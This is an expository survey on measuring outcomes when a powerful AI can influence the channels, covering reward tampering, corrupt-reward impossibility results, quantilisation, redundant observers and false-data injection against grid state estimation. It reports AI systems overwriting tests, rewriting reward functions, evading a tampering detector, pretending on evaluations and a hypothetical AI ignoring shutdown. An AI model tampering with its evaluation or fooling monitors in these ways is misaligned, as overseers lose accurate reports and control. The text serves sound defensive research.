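# Manipulation-resistant measurement of outcomes that a powerful AI can influence

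## How an outcome becomes a verdict, and where an AI can interfere

People mostly learn whether things are going well indirectly, through sources such as cameras, surveys, audits and archives. An AI system that acts in the same world may be able to influence all of them. Manipulation-resistant measurement is the study of when and how people can still recover the truth from such evidence. It draws on causal inference, computer security, institutional design, and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The *outcome* is the state of the world that people care about, as distinct from any report of it. A *channel* is a route by which information about the outcome travels, and the *overseer* is the person or body that uses this information to judge the outcome.

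### The SmartVault

A thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, shows how the problem can arise without malice. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators, that protects a diamond from thieves. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but the actuators are too complicated for them to operate, so they build an AI to do it.

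The core of that AI is a learned predictor. Given the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts the footage the camera would record next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then looks for action sequences whose predicted footage scores well, and the SmartVault carries out the highest-scoring one it finds.

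This search ranks sequences of actions by their predicted footage and makes no reference to the diamond itself. One sequence traps the thief, another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a fake on the pedestal, and a third tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. If the predicted footage is the same for all three, they rank equally, and the people judging the footage cannot correct the ranking because the difference is off camera.

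One remedy is to add more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and his co-authors favour using many independent sensors but do not rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They would rather train a "reporter", a component that answers questions from what the predictor internally represents. They call the SmartVault a simplified caricature. They use it to argue about what could happen in the worst case, and do not estimate how often it would happen.

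### From the world to the verdict

Several steps connect the diamond to the owners' verdict. A signal from the scene reaches a sensor, the sensor produces a reading, and a storage system records it. A person or an institution turns the records into reports, which the overseer uses to reach a verdict. Interference at any one of these steps can be enough to make the verdict wrong.

At the first link, a sensor can work perfectly and still mislead because someone has arranged the scene in front of it. This is *staging*, and it has already happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned simulated robotics tasks from people who compared short video clips of its behaviour. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, and the evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object.

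An AI can also interfere with the sensor itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper on simulating such problems, gives two hypothetical cases of interference with records and reports. In the first, an AI that runs a trading firm subtly changes the program that computes net profit, so the books show money the firm does not have. In the second, an AI that manages an economy influences how statisticians survey the unemployed, so the published unemployment rate falls although actual unemployment has not changed.

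Current systems supply the most evidence about the last link, the verdict. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes how coding models trained by reinforcement learning have overwritten the tests that score them, replaced the scoring function while the program ran, deleted assertions, and ended programs early to get a pass. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which language models were trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some then rewrote their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. The rate was below one per cent in the held-out environments, but neither retraining against gaming nor training for harmlessness brought it to zero. The review calls this evidence weak, partly because the training sequence was artificial.

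### Tampering as a causal path

All these cases share a structure that a small causal diagram can capture. Let S be the outcome, O the reading, and Θ everything about the measuring arrangement that determines how S shows up in O, so that O = O(S; Θ). An action A can change the reading along two routes:

- A → S → O runs through the outcome. The AI locks a door, the diamond stays, and the camera shows a diamond.
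- A → Θ → O runs around the outcome. The AI alters the camera, and the picture changes whatever happens to the diamond.

The first route is legitimate. *Tampering* is a change to what a channel reports by the second route. Everitt and colleagues count such a change as tampering only if the agent pushes Θ outside its intended range of variation. Some variation is harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and changes how the room maps onto its camera image.

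A camera pointed at a photograph still accurately shows what is in front of it. To cover this kind of staging, Everitt and his co-authors define the relationship between the reading and the world in terms of the features that matter to the task, rather than the full state of the world. Roughly, the test is whether the reading would change if such a feature changed. If the diamond is removed from a vault with no staging, the footage shows an empty pedestal. If a glass copy sits on the pedestal, the footage is the same wherever the real diamond is. The test therefore counts the glass copy and the hacked camera as the same kind of interference.

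Many actions use both routes at once, and then the question is how much of a change came by each. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a tool from causal inference that answers it, the path-specific effect. It compares an action *a* with a default action, here marked 0, and lets the difference spread along chosen arrows only. For a reading, the total change splits into two parts:

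O(Sₐ; Θₐ) − O(S₀; Θ₀) = [O(Sₐ; Θ₀) − O(S₀; Θ₀)] + [O(Sₐ; Θₐ) − O(Sₐ; Θ₀)]

The first bracket is the change that comes through the outcome, with the measuring arrangement held as it would have been by default. The second is the change that bypasses the outcome. Suppose unemployment would have been 8 per cent, an AI's policies lower it to 7, and its changes to the survey take another 2 points off the published figure, bringing that to 5. One point of the published fall is real and two are due to tampering. Farquhar and his co-authors propose training agents only on the first kind of effect, which removes the incentive to interfere with the protected part of the world, although the agent may still disturb it by accident.

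The split needs a causal model that the overseer may not have. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot in general identify these quantities, except for effects over a single time step. A similar difficulty arises with human institutions. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) studies agents who may either really change a feature or merely misreport it, using chronic illness among Medicare enrollees as its running example. It estimates the rate of misreporting, but it assumes a causal graph to do so. An overseer who sees only O does not automatically have such a graph, and an impossibility theorem for corrupt rewards confirms that readings alone cannot make up for its absence.

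### Two hard cases

An AI might find a broken camera in the vault and repair it. The repair changes the reading through Θ without changing the diamond. If every path around the outcome counted as tampering, this repair would count too. The intended range prevents this, because the repair moves Θ back into that range and the picture depends on the diamond again.

That answer covers a single repair better than a policy of repairs. An AI might fix every gauge that reads too low and leave alone every gauge that reads too high. Each repair passes the test on its own, yet the average reading rises with no change in the world. The overseer has to apply the definition to the whole set of gauges and to the rule the AI used to choose which ones to repair. Neglect causes the same problem. Kumar and colleagues admit they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions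 that a feedback mechanism needs, but they can measure the gap between the value that went into the mechanism and the value that came out.

In the second case, an overseer plans to ask a town's residents whether their water is safe, and the AI first tells them, accurately, what the laboratory found. This changes their answers without changing the water, but it resembles a repair because the answers become more accurate. Everitt et al. reach a related formal result that, under certain assumptions, an agent that treats people's feedback as evidence about a fixed fact can gain only by making that feedback more informative. This incentive can still cause harm, since the agent might forcefully interrogate people to learn more. True statements can also mislead if the AI leaves something out, for example by passing on nine good test results and withholding a bad one.

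If the survey is about what the residents want, the comparison with a camera no longer holds, because preferences may have no correct setting. Farquhar and his co-authors call such things "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Political beliefs are one of their examples. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) proposes a strict standard for this situation. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the goal the agent learns depends only on facts outside its control. One way to meet the standard is to have the agent aim at the answers people would have given if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Then nothing the agent tells the residents, true or false, changes what it aims at. However, the agent may also ignore a genuine change of mind that the harmless policy would never have prompted.

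Whether informing the residents counts as tampering therefore depends on the baseline, which could be the residents as they were or as they would be if well informed. The overseer has to choose between these, because a causal diagram doesn't determine which baseline to use.

### Tampering and poor proxies

A verdict can also be wrong when every instrument works as intended. An economic index that leaves out health will reward policies that sacrifice health, even if no one tampers with the surveys behind it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* uses the term "proxy failure" for the general pattern, in which optimising an imperfect proxy in a complex system creates a pressure that drives the proxy away from the goal.

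The two faults need different fixes. Adding health to the index does not stop an AI from corrupting the health survey, and even if the survey office is perfectly secure, the index it publishes can still omit health. Kumar and his co-authors distinguish the faults by two assumptions. Feedback is *accurate* if what the designer supplies represents what the designer wants, and *secure* if it arrives unaltered. Poor proxies violate the first assumption and tampering violates the second. Much of the literature groups both under "reward hacking", and the distinction is not perfectly clean, since Everitt and his co-authors class tampering with a reward function's inputs as one way of gaming the function.

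### The secure feedback assumption

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its reward. At each step, an *agent* observes the *state* of its *environment*, picks an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, along with a new state. Its rule for picking actions is its *policy*, and it learns a policy that maximizes the expected *return*, the total of future rewards. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Sutton and Barto's textbook, places the computation of reward outside the agent because this computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily."

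Kumar and colleagues, then at DeepMind, define the *secure feedback assumption* as the assumption that the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward. It holds well enough for a program playing a simulated game. They dropped it because a deployed agent is causally connected to the mechanism that gives it feedback. One of their examples is an AI assistant that learns from user surveys and enlarges the text on the user's screen. Enlarging text is an ordinary service, but it also changes the feedback if it makes part of the survey harder to notice.

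Their replacement adds one function, the corruption function c, to the standard model. The feedback provider issues true feedback D, but the agent receives c(S, K, D), where S is the new state of the world and K is what the agent asked. Because c depends on S, which the agent's actions change, the agent can affect its own feedback.

REALab, the simulator built on this idea, has no reward channel at all. Feedback reaches the agent through physical objects called registers, such as a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis encodes the reward. An agent that pushes a block changes the number. In one task agents could collect apples for reward, and their behaviour depended on the kind of feedback they learned from:

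- An agent trained on immediate reward went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples.
- An agent trained to imitate demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone.
- An agent trained on advice about the value of each action collected apples until it came close to a block, and then picked the block up.

These results show that the type of feedback changes the incentive to tamper. They give little evidence of how often tampering would occur elsewhere, because the researchers had to tune the distance to the blocks. When the blocks were too far away, agents never discovered what moving them did.

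Changing the evaluation channel is the most efficient path to reward only when tampering takes less effort than doing the work. That depends on the agent's ability and on how well the designers have isolated the feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is too general when it calls tampering the most efficient path on the ground that reward depends on the observed state and not the true one. Isolation can work for a time, but Everitt and his co-authors do not expect it to keep up with increasingly capable agents. In 2021 they wrote that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, which is out of date now that some coding models rewrite their own tests.

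### Why a whole future is harder to judge than a task

OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to estimate. The repair was easy because the task was short, the researchers were outside the simulation, and a failed attempt only meant another training run. Someone who has to judge whether a civilisation's future is going well has none of these advantages.

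Delay alone makes oversight much harder. If the outcome lies decades ahead, the overseer must act on early indicators, which have all the faults of other proxies. Meanwhile, the records needed for the eventual verdict have to survive in a world that the AI is helping to shape, and every year gives it more opportunities to alter them.

A society also has no way to check outcomes from outside the AI's influence, because its cameras, statisticians, archives and judges are all part of the world that the AI's actions change. REALab, by contrast, measures how well an agent really did with a true reward function, which reads the simulator's underlying state directly and which the agent cannot alter. The trading firm has a weaker check of the same type. It can sell its assets, and if assets recorded at $1 million sell for $10, something has corrupted the books. Selling everything is expensive, so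 the firm does it rarely and may lose a great deal before it discovers the problem.

Ordinary grading also relies on repetition. An examiner who passes a bad answer can catch the error on the next one, and a developer who discovers a faked result can penalise it and retrain. Both work only if someone can act on the discovery. In the most serious example from Kumar and his co-authors, an AI manages a large company whose owners increasingly depend on automated tools to understand what it is doing. Reported results improve for some time. Then the AI takes control of those tools and of the company's physical assets and ignores the owners' commands to shut down, while the rewards it observes stay high.

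## Why readings alone cannot reveal the true outcome

The owners of that company would see high rewards whether the AI was running it well or had seized it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) modeled this problem mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* and proved that readings cannot show which case holds without some assumption about how readings go wrong.

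### The corrupt reward model

The model is an earlier and simpler relative of the one Kumar and colleagues used for REALab. The world has a finite number of states, and each state s has three things attached to it:

- The *true reward* R(s), a number from 0 to 1, measures how good the state really is.
- The *observed reward* O(s) is the number the agent receives there.
- The *corruption function* C turns the first into the second, so that O(s) = Cₛ(R(s)).

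In a sound state, Cₛ leaves the number unchanged. One of the paper's examples of a corrupt state is a shower in which a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor, so that Cₛ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The mathematics is the same whatever causes an error, so the model covers software bugs and badly specified rewards as well as tampering. The model makes the agent's task easier in one respect by assuming that the agent always knows what state it is in.

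A policy's *regret* in a given world is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for that world. The agent does not know which world it is in, so Everitt and his co-authors judge a policy by its *worst-case regret*, the largest regret it has in any world the assumptions allow.

### The mirror world

Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If the true rewards and the corruption function could be anything at all, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

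1. Take any world and reverse its true rewards, so that R′(s) = 1 − R(s). Then change the corruption function to undo the reversal, so that C′ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x).
2. The observed rewards stay the same, because C′ₛ(R′(s)) = Cₛ(1 − (1 − R(s))) = Cₛ(R(s)). A policy can only respond to what the agent observes, so it behaves identically in both worlds.
3. At every step the two true rewards add up to 1. If the policy collects a total of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the mirror.
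4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the first world. The highest total in the mirror is then t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.
5. These two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m. But M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the first world. Starting from the world where this gap is widest gives the theorem.

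A two-state example is enough to show how this works. Suppose a town draws its water each day from one of two plants, North or South. North's gauge always reads 1 and South's always reads 0.

| | North's reading | North's true value | South's reading | South's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gauges | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed gauges | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that uses North on a share p of days loses an average of 1 − p per day if the gauges are honest and p per day if they are reversed. The larger of these two losses is always at least one half, and the agent can keep it at one half by tossing a fair coin each day to decide whether to use North. If the agent trusts the gauges instead, it loses nothing if they are honest and 1 per day if they are reversed. Another year of readings would not help it choose, because the readings are the same in both cases.

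Worst-case regret is at least one half per step, and it can be higher when there are more states. Suppose an agent can move freely among 100 states. All the readings might be identical, and only the state the agent visits least might have any value. The agent's regret is then at least 0.99 per step, whatever its policy.

### Using readings only as evidence

An obvious response is to treat the reading as evidence about the true reward instead of maximising it. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that does this. It assigns a probability to every possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and then maximises the expected *true* reward. If it decides that a state's high reading is probably false, it avoids that state.

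They also make the agent's task easier. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. Good states are common. For any number δ, at most a share δ of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Only a few states are corrupt, and two corrupt states are enough for the result to hold.

The agent can still do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are 100 states and the agent has visited them all. For nearly any starting probabilities, some set of readings makes one state look best to it. But that state could truly be worth 0.01, the lowest value allowed, while the state with the lowest reading is truly worth 1. Only two readings are false in this world, so it satisfies every assumption, and it produces exactly the readings the agent has seen. The agent stays permanently in the state that looks best, and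 its regret approaches 0.99 per step. An agent that simply seeks the highest reading can do equally badly.

This is a worst case, and the agent may have thought that world very unlikely. No other policy would do better on average, weighted by the agent's own starting probabilities. That would be a reasonable defence if errors fell at random, but a search for high readings tends to find states where the readings are too high. In the examples that motivated the paper, the corrupt states were the ones the agent preferred. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent scored highly by going around in a loop and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

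### What assumptions buy

Designers may be able to make some states safe, such as the laboratory where they built the agent. Safe states help little in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so no reading from elsewhere can contradict the inflated one in the shower. They are more useful in what Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* reinforcement learning, where the agent can learn about one state while in another. A supervisor in the laboratory could evaluate what the robot did in the shower, for example. The agent can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state can be observed from a safe one. It can also do so if at most q states are corrupt and each state can be observed from more than 2q states, because a majority of those observations must then be correct.

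The second view has to come from outside the corrupt state. In one example, an agent infers what a person wants by watching her act, but her only informative actions take place in a state where the agent misperceives them. The agent wrongly concludes that she prefers this state, so it stays there.

Without an outside view, a limit on the number of corrupt states can still help an agent that randomises. *Quantilisation*, an idea Everitt and his co-authors take from Jessica Taylor, means choosing at random among good options instead of taking the one that looks best. The agent explores, lists every state whose reading is at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. Let ε be the share of all states that are corrupt. The bound follows in three steps:

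- Because good states are plentiful, the list contains at least a share 1 − δ of all states.
- At most a share ε are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most ε/(1 − δ).
- A sound state on the list is worth at least δ, and a corrupt one may be worth 0.

The average true reward is therefore at least δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)). Corruption can also make a good state look bad and so shorten the list, but then fewer corrupt states are left to be wrongly included, and the bound still holds. The guarantee is strongest at δ = 1 − √ε, where regret is at most 1 − (1 − √ε)².

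If 1 percent of states are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.9. Out of 100 states, at least ten are on the list and at most one of them is false, so the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and regret is at most 0.19. With a stricter threshold of 0.98, the list might have only two states, one of them false, which lowers the guaranteed average to 0.49. If 25 percent of states are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.5, half the list may be false, and regret can be as high as 0.75.

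| Share of states corrupt | Threshold δ | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the earlier example, with two corrupt states out of 100, quantilisation caps regret at about 0.26, where the evidence-using agent could approach 0.99.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and a few goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, a standard learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77, though results varied a lot between runs. With one goal tile, the same agent earned 0.05, so the method relies heavily on there being many good states. It also relies on the agent being able to stay in one place. Everitt and colleagues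 extend the bound to agents that must keep moving, but the extended bound is often weak.

### When the system chooses what to corrupt

The quantilisation bound holds even if an adversary chooses which states are corrupt, as long as it cannot predict the random draw. The bound is not guaranteed if the adversary can also choose how many states are corrupt. Suppose designers set the threshold at 0.9 because they expect 1 percent corruption, and exactly ten of the 100 states should have readings that high. A system that can corrupt eleven states could push those ten readings below the threshold and raise one bad state's reading above it. The list of states that meet the threshold would then contain only the bad one.

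A powerful system might not need eleven separate acts. If every district's figures pass through the same statistics program, one change to that program corrupts them all. The share of corrupt states then rises to 100 percent and the bound on regret rises to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function stays fixed, and they list corruption that the agent can influence as an open question.

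The limit may also loosen as systems improve. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove within an economic model that an optimised agent puts too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover. They also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that above some level of capability the agent gains more by degrading the evaluation itself than by working harder on the task, where extra effort brings diminishing returns. If they are right, a corruption rate measured on a weak system does not reliably predict the rate for a strong one.

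An experiment in REALab gives more direct evidence that such rates can shift. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained a neural network to detect tampering. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. When they used the detector to penalise a new agent during training, that agent learned to shift the two blocks that encoded its reward a little at a time, alternating between them. It tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

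Assumptions about what corruption looks like have the same weakness. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that similar states have similar true rewards and that corrupt readings differ sharply from those of neighbouring states. Under these conditions, their algorithm identifies every corrupt state. In two small grid worlds, an agent using it reached the best possible true reward of 64, while an agent that trusted the readings reached 48. The agent using the algorithm needed about twice as many episodes as one given the true rewards. But a system that raised readings gradually across neighbouring states would create no spike for the algorithm to detect. Smoothness alone does not rule out the mirror world either, since 1 − R is as smooth as R.

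Pretending is the strategic version of the same problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models a test in which an AI can comply, defect or pretend. An AI that pretends serves its own aims as well as it can without any risk of detection, so the evaluator cannot tell pretending from complying. A misaligned AI never complies, because it gains more by pretending than by complying. The evaluator should therefore expect a clean test record both from an aligned system and from a misaligned one that pretends.

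### Later results that tighten the limit

The original theorem allows any corruption, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a much milder kind is enough to hide the true outcome. In its setting, language models are trained on answers checked by an automatic verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The complete training record, including every answer, score and gradient, is the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Knowing that errors exist does not help much, because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" among accepted answers leaves the record unchanged. For the same reason, no correction based on this record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the correct ones.

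More detailed evidence may not help either. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026), a learner can request audits that reveal hidden events during a task. If it does not know whether those events make the outcome good or bad, there are again two possible worlds with identical evidence and reversed outcomes. In at least one of them, a learner that never checks the outcome itself has at least a 50% chance of a regret of V − ½ or more, where V is the best attainable value. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related limit on training systems to answer honestly.

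A preference for simpler explanations may not be enough to rule out reversed gauges. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether such a preference helps to infer what people want from how they behave. Any behaviour that fits a person pursuing a goal also fits a person who has the opposite goal and chooses the actions that serve it worst. Reversing both the goal and the way of choosing actions adds very little to the description, so a preference for simplicity barely separates the two explanations.

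*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) dismisses no-free-lunch theorems as absurd for real situations, because they treat all observations as equally possible and ignore the structure of the world. This is a good reply to theorems that average over structureless worlds, but a weaker one to the mirror argument, since a town with reversed gauges has as much structure as a town with accurate gauges.

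### Why measurement can still work

The theorem applies to an overseer who knows nothing about the channel except its readings, but people usually know more. An engineer who built North's gauge knows, independently of its readings, how it responds to dirty water. Each such fact rules out some corruption functions, and the mirror argument fails once one of these facts rules out the mirror. In the town, a single trustworthy laboratory test of North's water would be enough to rule it out.

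In a game from Nik Khah's *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), two buttons pay different amounts, and the reported payouts may reverse after four rounds. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to lie, and the reports cannot show which because they are identical in both cases. One independently verified result settles the question, because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops. Without that rule, one check would establish only what happened in one round.

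The overseer also has to use the check correctly. When Nik Khah gave language models the verified result, a model with 72 billion parameters caught every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest one a liar 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed. The models were older and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so these figures may not reflect how current systems perform.

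Checking a small sample of outcomes can be enough to correct training. Moya and his co-authors gave a small language model a digit-replacement task in which the verifier checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent of its answers were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2 percent of answers were correct. This result exceeds their formal guarantee, which requires audits to cover every wrong answer the model might give. In an arithmetic experiment, Wang found that verifying 5 percent of responses gave 98 percent accuracy, the same as verifying all of them, while training on the flawed reward alone reduced accuracy from 82 to 32 percent. In both experiments, the model could not influence the audits.

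An agent that can influence all its feedback can sometimes still learn from it, if the damage has a known form. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. Their agent takes one action but learns from a supervisor's rating of a second, independently drawn action. Tampering then raises the ratings of all actions equally and gives no advantage to the action that caused it. In REALab, tampering occurred in 78 percent of episodes under standard training and in 6 percent under this method, which matches the rate for an agent trained on feedback it could not influence. The assumption excludes the mirror world, because adding a constant never reverses a ranking. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption also excludes many realistic forms of corruption. Their method also needs a supervisor who can judge the long-term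 consequences of an action.

Mahran (2026) states in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an evaluator's verdict can depend only on differences the evaluator can perceive, so two situations that look the same to it get the same verdict. Adding a channel helps only if it separates situations that look the same through the existing channels. When the evaluator checks the channels against one another, a system that controls one channel can hide a difference only if no channel outside its influence detects it.

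## Independent channels and how many may be corrupted

An overseer who suspects that a system controls some channels can compare them with others. If the overseer can put an upper limit on how many channels are corrupt, they can calculate exactly how many are needed in total.

### Why two corrupt observers call for five

If a state has no safe view, the theorem of Everitt and colleagues requires more than 2q views of it, where q is the largest number that may be corrupt. Suppose several inspection stations each report whether North's water is clean, and at most two of them are corrupt, so q = 2.

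- With five stations, at least three are sound. Sound stations all report the truth, so the majority is right.
- With four stations, two might report clean water and two dirty water. Either pair could be the corrupt one, and nothing in the reports shows which.
- With three stations, a unanimous report must be true, because at least one of the three is sound. If they disagree, the overseer knows that something is corrupt but not what the water is like.

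If at most q channels are corrupted, any q + 1 channels that agree must be right, and having 2q + 1 channels guarantees that at least q + 1 will agree. With q = 2, three stations are enough to raise an alarm, but five are needed to guarantee an answer.

A small example from Everitt and colleagues shows how much the extra views add. There are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sees 0 in one state and 1 in the other, so three of the four combinations of true rewards remain possible. If the agent can observe both rewards from each state, and both views show 0 and 1, only that combination is possible, because any other would require both states to be corrupt.

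The theorem counts observers separately for each state, so a hundred stations that watch North don't help check South. It also assumes that corruption depends on where the observer is, not on what it observes. This assumption fits the robot whose sensor fails only in the shower, but it fits human misjudgement less well, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that such errors need different assumptions. They are more hopeful about agents that learn values from stories, because an agent can hear a story about almost any state from almost anywhere. But if all the stories come from one archive, someone who rewrites the archive corrupts them all.

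As with the mirror world, the reports themselves cannot reveal q, so the overseer has to know it from some other source.

### Sensors on a physical system

Control engineers have found a similar limit for machinery under attack. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) considers a plant with p sensors, some of which an attacker can make report any value. The plant's state x changes by a known rule, x(t+1) = Ax(t), and the sensors report y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t), where e(t) is the error the attacker adds, with a zero entry for every uncorrupted sensor. The sensors may measure different things, such as the pressure in one pipe and the flow in another, because the known equations connect them.

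The overseer can recover the starting state despite q corrupt sensors exactly when any two different starting states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states produced different readings on only 2q sensors, an attacker could falsify q of them in the first state and the other q in the second, so that the overseer received the same data in both cases. This is the mirror argument with a limit on how many sensors can be falsified.

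Fewer than half of the p sensors can therefore be corrupt. For almost all choices of A and C, the overseer can tolerate any number below half, so up to two out of five or 49 out of 100.

"Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and real plants may be exceptions. If only three of five sensors respond to the level in a certain tank, the overseer can tolerate only one corrupt sensor, because two would be enough to fake that level. Finding the limit for a particular plant is hard because the simplest method may have to check 2ᵖ combinations of the p sensors. Taking more readings can raise the limit only until the number of time steps equals the number of variables in the state.

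Fawzi and colleagues recover the state by looking for the smallest set of corrupt sensors that would explain all the data. They assume that the overseer knows the plant's equations and that the set of corrupt sensors stays the same during the measurement. They defend the second assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. That is reasonable for a power station measured over a few seconds, but much less so for a society measured over decades, because an AI could keep taking over more channels and could also change how the society works.

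### False readings that agree with each other

Operators often look for corrupt sensors by checking whether the readings are consistent, as power companies do with the meters on an electricity grid. Power companies often use the linear model z = Hx + e, where z is the readings, x is the grid's state, H describes the grid's layout, and e is ordinary meter error. A computer finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large.

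This catches many broken meters, but an attacker who knows H can avoid it. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, consider an attacker who adds Hc to the readings, where c is any error the attacker wants to introduce. The best-fitting state then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

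The residual has not changed, so the alarm stays silent however large c is.

A grid with two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, and three meters illustrates this. One meter measures x₁, one measures x₂, and one measures their difference.

| | Meter 1 (x₁) | Meter 2 (x₂) | Meter 3 (x₁ − x₂) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Meter 1 raised by 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Meters 1 and 3 raised by 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes, with x₁ = 4 |

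The check establishes only that the readings fit some possible state of the grid. With two meters under control, the attacker can choose which.

In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to corrupt only ten to put a chosen error into one chosen variable. When any undetected error would do, they needed at most four, and an ordinary computer found the attack in about a tenth of a second. Two different states of this grid can therefore produce readings that differ on no more than four meters. By the condition that Fawzi and colleagues derive, this means a single set of readings cannot guarantee the true state even if only two meters are corrupt.

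The attack is difficult for an outsider because it requires access to the meters and an up-to-date map of the grid. The map changes with every repair, and power companies normally keep it in their control centres. Liu and colleagues also point out that their linear model is less accurate for large grids, and that experienced operators might notice something odd. An AI that ran the grid would already have the map and probably access to the meters.

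Securing a few well-chosen meters can be a better defence than adding many ordinary ones. If Meters 1 and 2 are secure, the overseer knows both unknowns, and any change to Meter 3 alone that exceeds ordinary meter error produces an inconsistency. Similarly, in larger grids, if the secure meters determine every unknown, any false state would require changing at least one of their readings. The secure meters serve the same purpose as the safe states in the theorem on corrupt rewards.

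### What a common cause does

An overseer may have only an estimate of how likely each channel is to be corrupt, not a firm limit on how many are. Suppose there are three channels and each is corrupt with probability 0.1. If they are independent, the probability that all three are corrupt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose half of each channel's risk comes from a single event that corrupts all three, such as a bad update to shared software. This event has probability 0.05. To keep each channel's total risk at 0.1, each must also have a probability of about 0.053 of being corrupted on its own when the event does not happen. The probability that all three are corrupt is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 0.05. That is about fifty times the 0.001 for independent channels, although each channel's total risk is unchanged.

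Adding channels does little to reduce this risk:

| Number of channels | Majority corrupt, if independent | Majority corrupt, if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.051 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 0.050 |

Increasing the number of channels from three to nine makes a false majority about thirty times less likely if the channels are independent. If they share a cause of corruption, the probability of a false majority can't fall below 0.05, however many channels are added.

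These figures cover accidental failures. A system trying to corrupt the channels would look for a cause of failure they share, so the overseer should count how many separate acts it would take to corrupt them. Five cameras that store their footage on one server should count as one vote. To withstand q such acts, the overseer needs more than 2q groups of channels, with no point of attack shared between groups.

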